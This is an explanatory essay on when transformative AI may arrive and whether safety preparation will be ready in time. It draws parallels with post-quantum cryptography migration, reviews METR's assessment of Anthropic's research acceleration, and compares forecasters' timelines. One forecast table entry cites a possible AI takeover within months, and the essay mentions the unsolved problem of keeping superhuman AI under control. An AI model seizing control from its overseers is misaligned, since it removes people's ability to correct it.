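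The result holds only when the *mean* stays fixed. In the worked example, the median stayed fixed and the mean rose by six years. The expected shortfall still went up for both jobs, but it would have gone down for a long enough job. For a twenty-year job, widening the spread around a ten-year median reduces the expected shortfall from 9.6 to 8.9 years, because the long right tail includes futures with much more time. Widening the spread by the same amount while holding the mean at 10.5 years raises the shortfall from 9.6 to 11.6 years.

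So uncertainty can reduce the expected shortfall only if it comes with a later average date, which needs evidence of its own.

Climate economics has a parallel result. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, responded to people who treat uncertainty about global warming as a reason not to cut emissions. They showed that if damage is a convex function of warming, so that each further degree does more harm than the one before, then greater uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide means greater expected damage. Their conclusion depends on an empirical claim about how damage grows. For AI, the shortfall is convex by definition, and the empirical question is whether harm grows in proportion to it.

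### When the amount of work is also uncertain

So far L, the time needed to make transformative AI safe, has been a fixed number, but nobody knows it exactly. Suppose L is also lognormal, with a median of five years and a log-spread of 0.5, which gives an 80% interval of 2.6 to 9.5 years. If L and T are independent, the squares of their log-spreads add, so with the narrow forecast of T the combined log-spread is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58.

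The chance of being late then rises from 1% to 12%, and the expected shortfall from two days to four months, although the forecast of AI's arrival hasn't changed. With the wide forecast of T, the chance of being late rises only from 24% to 27%. Uncertainty about the work matters most to people who think they know the date. Someone sure that AI would arrive in 2036 could still have little idea whether the safeguards would be ready.

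It also matters whether T and L move together. Suppose AI will arrive in 5 or 15 years, with even odds, and the safeguards will take 4 or 12 years, also with even odds. There are three simple ways to combine these forecasts:

- *Together.* Early arrival goes with the short job and late arrival with the long one. The work is never late.
- *Independently.* In one case out of four, AI arrives in 5 years and the safeguards take 12. The chance of being late is 25%.
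- *In opposition.* Early arrival always goes with the long job. The chance of being late is 50%, by seven years each time.

Forecasts of T alone or L alone would be the same in all three cases, but the danger ranges from no shortfall to a 50% chance of a seven-year shortfall.

It isn't clear whether the time until transformative AI arrives (T) and the time needed to prepare for it (L) would rise and fall together. If AI systems come to do much of the safety research themselves, rapid progress could shorten both. If rapid progress comes from new designs that nobody understands, AI could arrive early and preparation could take longer. Either way, predicting whether preparation will be late requires estimating T and L jointly.

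### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have reasoned like this for years. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could break the two most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one or knows when someone will. The remedy is *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods that should resist quantum computers, and organisations need years to install it.

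Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed that people should worry if x + y > z, where x is the number of years data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration to new encryption will take, and z is the number of years until someone has a machine that can break the old encryption.

In the terms used here, z is the arrival time T, and x + y is the required preparation time L. The sum includes the secrecy period x because spies can copy encrypted data today and wait for a machine that can read it. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already doing this. A message sent on the last day before the migration ends must stay secret for another x years.

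Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, and it will finish its migration at the end of 2030, about four years from now. Here x + y = 14, so the hospital is safe only if no code-breaking machine exists before the end of 2040. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft and other companies have warned that one could appear within five years. If it came at the end of 2031, the hospital would have finished migrating a year earlier and might think its records were safe. But anyone who had copied its traffic in December 2030 could read those records nine years too soon.

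If the hospital finished in 2028 instead, the shortfall would be seven years, and spies could not use anything they copied in 2029 or 2030. They could still use anything they copied earlier. When x alone is larger than z, as it is here, even a migration that finished tonight would be too late for some of the data, though it would protect everything the hospital sent from tomorrow on.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are mostly less urgent. A thief gains little by forging the signature on a payment that the bank checked years ago, so x is close to zero. Equipment that can't change how it checks signatures is an exception. If a machine in a power station accepts only programs with an old-style signature and stays in service for fifteen years, those fifteen years play the same role as x. The NSA singles out such equipment because its owners may have to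 replace the hardware.

In the inequality, y and z are guesses, though all three terms are used as known numbers. Suppose a bank needs six years for x and y together, and its experts put the median for z at ten years. The bank passes Mosca's test if it uses the median, but if the experts' log-spread is 1.0, there is a 30% chance that the machine will arrive within six years. The bank should estimate how likely x + y is to exceed z and decide how large a chance it can accept.

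Cryptographers have one large advantage over people preparing for transformative AI because they already know what to install. The US standards agency, NIST, published its post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Most of the remaining work is finding and replacing old encryption in millions of systems, which is slow. Nobody has published an equivalent standard for keeping superhuman AI under control, so for AI, L includes research of unknown length as well as installation.

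### The official deadlines

Governments have set migration deadlines without knowing when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June, requires federal agencies to use post-quantum methods in their "high value assets" and "high impact systems", for establishing keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order doesn't explain why signatures get an extra year, but the gap fits Mosca's reasoning, since spies can copy an encrypted message today and read it later, while they usually can't exploit an old signature in the same way.

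News reports disagree about the order's deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, write that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish. The order's text sets neither deadline. NIST's own timetable does include 2035. Its final plan for retiring the old cryptographic methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), forbids them under NIST's standards after that year, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

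These were the main target dates at the end of October 2026:

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Quantum-resistant methods in all new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| US agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | Key establishment | End of 2030 |
| US agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |
| Users of NIST standards generally | No more quantum-vulnerable methods | After 2035 |
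| Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK | Milestones for critical government systems | 2028 to 2030 |
| Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Full migration | 2029 |

In its October guidance, which Coker quotes, NIST warned that the federal deadlines "leave little margin" and that agencies and their suppliers would have to act at once to meet them.

### What changed in November and December 2026

Two separate pieces of news arrived within three days. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It described a theoretical attack that poses no practical threat today, but the company said its long-term confidence in the two standards had fallen somewhat. A practical attack on this *replacement* encryption would have forced organisations to migrate again, making y much longer.

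On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. This news concerned the old encryption, and could shorten z. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that the discoveries don't pose an "immediate and widespread threat", but they asked industry to upgrade quickly. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

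The officials didn't say which methods were affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, tried to infer them from the NSA's list of methods to look for and remove. The list includes the most common elliptic curves, those with 256-bit keys, but not RSA. He reasoned that a quantum method wouldn't be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum computers, and nobody had mentioned one. He concluded that AI had probably found a way for ordinary computers to attack those curves, perhaps at great expense.

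This inference may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened the listed methods, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to move quickly.

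If Valsorda is right, people had been estimating the wrong z. They were watching the progress of quantum hardware, but the danger came from mathematics, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of quantum computers could have given too late a date for when the encryption would fail. Fortunately, the remedy is the same, because the executive order defines post-quantum cryptography as methods designed to resist ordinary computers as well as quantum ones.

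The officials' advice changed mainly in its pace. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. According to Valsorda, it even accepted a widely available hybrid of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, apparently because the ideal version would take too long. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. It is also preparing an earlier schedule for retiring the old methods, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), although its final timetable was then about five weeks old.

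The NCSC, Britain's national cybersecurity centre, kept the timelines it had already set and called for urgent action in line with them. Otto reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

American officials may also be trying to make z longer. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down AI companies' research on breaking encryption and proposed rules for any such work that continues. If the report is accurate, this could delay further discoveries at those companies, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from making them. Soghoian thinks halting the research is unwise and won't work.

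None of this shortened y, the time migration takes. An organisation that had already moved its connections to ML-KEM had little reason to be alarmed by the warning, at least about its secrets. One that had relied on having until 2035 still has to find, replace and test the same systems as in October, and may have far less time to do it. Soghoian fears that such organisations will now rush a job as large as the Y2K repairs, without the years of planning and testing, and will knock out important systems.

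## When do forecasters now expect transformative AI?

In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects powerful AI sooner than his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

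In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and companies had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also reports new predictions by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Ege Erdil and Toby Ord, among others, have medians more than ten years away. Ord's essay for Forethought also quotes an average from the forecasting site Metaculus.

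| Who | Date of forecast | Event | Median or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective slowdown |
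| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months | Development continues at its present pace |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | – |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | – |
| Ege Erdil | 2026 | AI beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | – |
| Ege Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | – |
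| Metaculus users | Quoted in 2026 | AGI | About 5 years away | – |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years | – |

The later forecasts still include a substantial chance of an early arrival. Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, and Erdil gives roughly the same chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Either probability is high enough to support the argument for preparing now.

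People who run AI companies have mostly predicted early dates. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic went further and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which predates METR's assessment, gives that about a 6% chance. Company leaders can see unreleased models that outsiders can't, but they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress, so it's hard to know how much weight their dates deserve. That is one reason an outside group's look inside the companies had such an effect.

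### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to data about its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use, and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic models for the work.

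The main public evidence of a recent speedup is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it would previously have made in two.

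The figure of 1.9 depends on several choices. Other analyses of the same benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. In the first case, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may not be real.

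The estimate also relies on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. Including the newer internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

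The cause of the acceleration is less clear. METR guesses that AI is now responsible for perhaps 80% of it, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

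Outside readers can't check much of this, including the reasons for the 80% figure and for the claim about bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

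Other details affect how much to trust the result. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but ended the check before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

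Anthropic's private figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. This agreement makes it less likely that METR misunderstood what it saw, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both were looking at Anthropic's data.

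### Why a doubling implies much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute keeps growing as before, doubling total progress from two units to four would require software progress to triple, from one unit to three. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is about right, but widens this to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it is due to AI.

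Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, doubling software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten times, and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

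By this she means that Anthropic's researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from their internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. She writes that if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

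Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI explains less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but that does not rule out growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45.

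If AI triples a company's effective labour and the company also triples its research compute, software progress triples. AI's help alone would have made progress 3^0.55 = 1.83 times as fast, so AI accounts for 0.83 of the two extra units of speed, or about 41%. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

This matters for forecasts because a company can't keep expanding its research compute at such a rate indefinitely, whereas better AI might keep producing better AI. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. If AI causes only 45% of the extra 0.9, it multiplies the pace by about 1.4, and forecasts that start from 1.7 give dates that are too early.

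### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project begins with simple extrapolations that anyone can check by hand. The easiest one comes from August, when Lifland and colleagues used it to predict the automated coder. It extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity they assume to grow exponentially is uplift minus one. The model needs three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

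- an uplift of 2 in August 2026
- a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one
- an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives

Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028:

| Date | Uplift minus one | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5 |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9 |
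| April 2028 | 16 | 17 |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20 |

All three inputs are informed guesses. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo weighed an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4 against a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was biased downward because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 4 instead of 2 moves the answer to September 2027. Starting from 1.04 moves it only to the spring of 2030, because a quantity that doubles every five months grows quickly even from a low start.

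The doubling time matters just as much. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened that estimate to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was further ahead than the long-term trend would predict. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027, while 10 months gives early 2030.

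The group also extrapolated from company revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

The forecasters then adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. For instance, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. His final median was January 2029, compared with November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

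After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues turned to the superhuman AI researcher and tried several more extrapolations:

- *Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. If AI's taste keeps improving in a straight line at its recent rate, a SAR arrives in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about the inputs.
- *Labour uplift* is how much AI speeds up all the work of research staff, as the staff themselves report it. Exponential growth gives mid-2028.
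- *Automation levels* come from a graph that Anthropic published of how much of its research and development AI carries out, and how independently. Extending the trends gives late 2027.
- *Uplift per point of capability* has been growing, so that each further point on the capability index now speeds up software research by more than the last one did. Extending this gives December 2027 if the staff's own estimates are accurate, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago.
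- *Tom Davidson's toy model* gives superintelligence in about a year, on the assumption that better software alone can keep the feedback going without more hardware. A SAR would then arrive some time in 2027.

Most of these methods leave out the most important part of the theory, that AI speeds up its own development. In the group's simulation, the AI Futures Model, more capable AI speeds up research, which produces even more capable AI. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so the group runs the simulation many times with different values.

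To bring in METR's evidence, the group kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In half of these runs, a SAR arrived by February 2027. The dates became later when the group also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. An increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast, but in most of the runs that passed the first test, the speedup was growing even faster.

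Filtering is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the simulation is basically right. But even the group's most aggressive August forecast gave such a fast pace less than a 4% chance, so filtering with those inputs discards more than 96% of the runs and bases the new forecast on the rest. When something so unlikely happens, there is a fair chance that the simulation is wrong and that the surviving runs match the evidence for the wrong reasons. The group looked for its mistakes and reached no strong conclusion, though it thinks errors are very unlikely to overturn the main result.

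The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on data from one company, Anthropic. Several depend on its employees' impressions or on METR's redacted assessment. If Anthropic's progress slows for a reason that does not appear in these sources, most of the forecasts will be wrong together.

### Reasons to expect it later

Sceptics have long distrusted what AI companies' employees say about their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged its staff survey to be weak evidence, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic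 employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that AI helps as much as giving every employee four times as many working hours.

Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI often writes longer programs than people would, and engineers ask it for minor tools they would never have written themselves. Coding is also only part of research. If it is half, nothing else has sped up, and the new code is as useful as the old, Cotra's formula (with code and other work as the two inputs) turns eight times the code into √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

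These doubts are a serious problem for the August model and the labour-uplift extrapolation, which both start from people's reports of their own speed. They are less of a problem for METR's factor of 1.9, which comes from the models' test scores.

But test scores have a weakness too, because benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks with clear answers. Lorica doubts that the finding extends to more complex real-world work, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR calls the link uncertain. The AI that ran the Stockholm café badly would probably have done well on most of Anthropic's benchmarks. Those benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that Anthropic's models already get most of the questions right, so the scores are a weaker measure of further progress.

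I expect this to delay some milestones more than others. Much of AI research has clear answers, since a new training method either raises a model's scores or doesn't. Choosing which method to try is less clear-cut, and running a hospital or negotiating a treaty is much less so. An AI could therefore overtake AI researchers well before it matched top experts in every other field.

The acceleration may also be temporary. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment, includes two explanations that don't involve AI improving itself. Anthropic had been behind on the capability index and may have caught up. It may also have made one unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future progress forward without making the next step any faster. METR's data count against the compute explanation. Catching up is harder to dismiss,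 because the acceleration falls to 1.4 when other developers are included.

Epoch AI found in April that AI progress had accelerated on three of its four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can raise the pace for a while even if people do all the research. Forecasters who extend the recent trend are assuming that people or AI will keep finding such techniques.

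Many people accept that AI will soon do intellectual work better than humans but expect it to change the physical world slowly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that this belief now lies behind much of the disagreement about how urgent the danger is. She asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. People who agree on when AGI will arrive could still give very different answers. Someone who says two years expects factories, power stations and laboratories to slow progress, while someone who says fifty expects the world of 2030 to be unrecognisable.

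### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Part of the spread in the table comes from people forecasting different things. Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median timeline of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. By her definition, a leading company has fully automated its AI research when it could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. A much weaker milestone, which could come years earlier, is the point at which AI could make any research progress on its own, however slowly.

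However, tripling the AI Futures Project's median wait from one year to three only moves its forecast from late 2027 to late 2029, about a decade before Ord's and Erdil's medians. Dates can differ much more when some definitions involve physical work or the whole economy. Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029, but doesn't reach 50% for full automation until 2040.

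Forecasters disagree even about nearly the same event. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Erdil gives AI that surpasses any human expert about a 20% chance, even though his forecast allows an extra year. His milestone may be slightly harder to reach, because TED-AI only has to match top experts, but most of the gap must come from different interpretations of the evidence.

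Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland of the AI Futures Project share a definition, a model and a data set. In August, their medians for the arrival of the automated coder were just over two years apart, but Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. The forty-year gap comes from different judgements about how likely it is that the whole approach is missing something.

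Forecasts also differ because they assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that condition, but also sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The unconditional chance is then 40%. A reader who saw both numbers without the condition might think they came from two people who disagreed about the technology.

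Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Definitions probably explain most of the difference between forecasts of a SAR in 2027 and of superintelligence by 2030, since people who expect one usually expect the other to follow. They explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and Ord, because his threshold includes AI that could take over if it were misaligned, and the group expects a SAR to lead to such AI quickly. Ord differs mainly because he spreads his probability across the views of experts who disagree, reasoning that any of them may see something the others have missed. He also wrote his essay before METR's assessment came out, so his median of 2038 doesn't reflect the evidence that changed the others' forecasts.

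## How often have forecasts been wrong, and in which direction?

Some of the most famous AI forecasts gave dates that were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Sixty-one years later, there is still a lot of work that machines can't do. In November 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later said that the reporter had misquoted him.

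Experts on other technologies have made forecasts that were far too late. The usual example is Wilbur Wright's prediction that human flight was fifty years away, but the evidence for it is a speech he gave in Paris in 1908, when he had already flown and could joke about it. A biography that his brother authorised gives the figure as a thousand years.

In September 1933 *The Times* reported that Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, had told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford was less sure in private and had advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

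Enrico Fermi's low estimate of the chance of a nuclear chain reaction may have been reasonable, even though his own team produced one in December 1942. Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so a single outcome can't tell us whether 10% was a reasonable estimate.

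These stories show that well-informed people can be wrong by decades in either direction. Like Wright's, they are famous because the errors were large, so we can't use them to estimate how often such errors happen.

The record for AI also has a less obvious bias. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to have failed. Simon's date passed in 1985, but no one can yet mark a forecast of 2080 as wrong. A list of failed AGI predictions will therefore contain only predictions that were too early, however good or bad forecasters are.

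Collections of recent predictions have a similar problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public forecasts about AI. By September, five had been settled and four of those were wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists and Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Prominent predictions tend to be bold, so this is a poor sample of forecasters in general. A tally of hits and misses also doesn't distinguish predictions that come true a few months late from those that come true thirty years late.

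The fairest test we have is to ask many people about the same intermediate steps in advance, and score all the answers.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In October, Todd checked forecasts by experts, company leaders and himself against eighteen months of AI progress. He had joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). At the start of 2025, a separate survey by the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would be by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

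The questions mostly concerned benchmarks. FrontierMath consists of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to repair real software. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The annualised revenue figures project a recent month's revenue over a whole year.

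| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | AI Digest respondents | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Panel's experts | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panel members | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
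| SWE-bench Verified | AI Digest respondents | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the wrong forecasts underestimated the speed of progress, and some errors were very large. The panel's experts answered the question about LiveCodeBench Pro between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and a model reached the score they forecast for 2030 almost immediately. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that the test set had only fifteen hard problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of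 2025, which would be eight problems.

The forecast for FrontierMath was excellent partly because of lucky timing. While the AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who replied before that announcement was already too low by the end of 2024. People who replied later gave much higher forecasts.

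The AI Digest's respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to the survey's outdated starting figure, which was $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three, in line with growth in earlier years. The correct figure would still have left those forecasts too low, since tripling it gives $19.2 billion and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

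Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years, but someone who assumed it would keep gaining two points every six months would expect only 10%.

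### Who did best?

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

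Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so superforecasters are not always slow to believe in new technology. The experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public.

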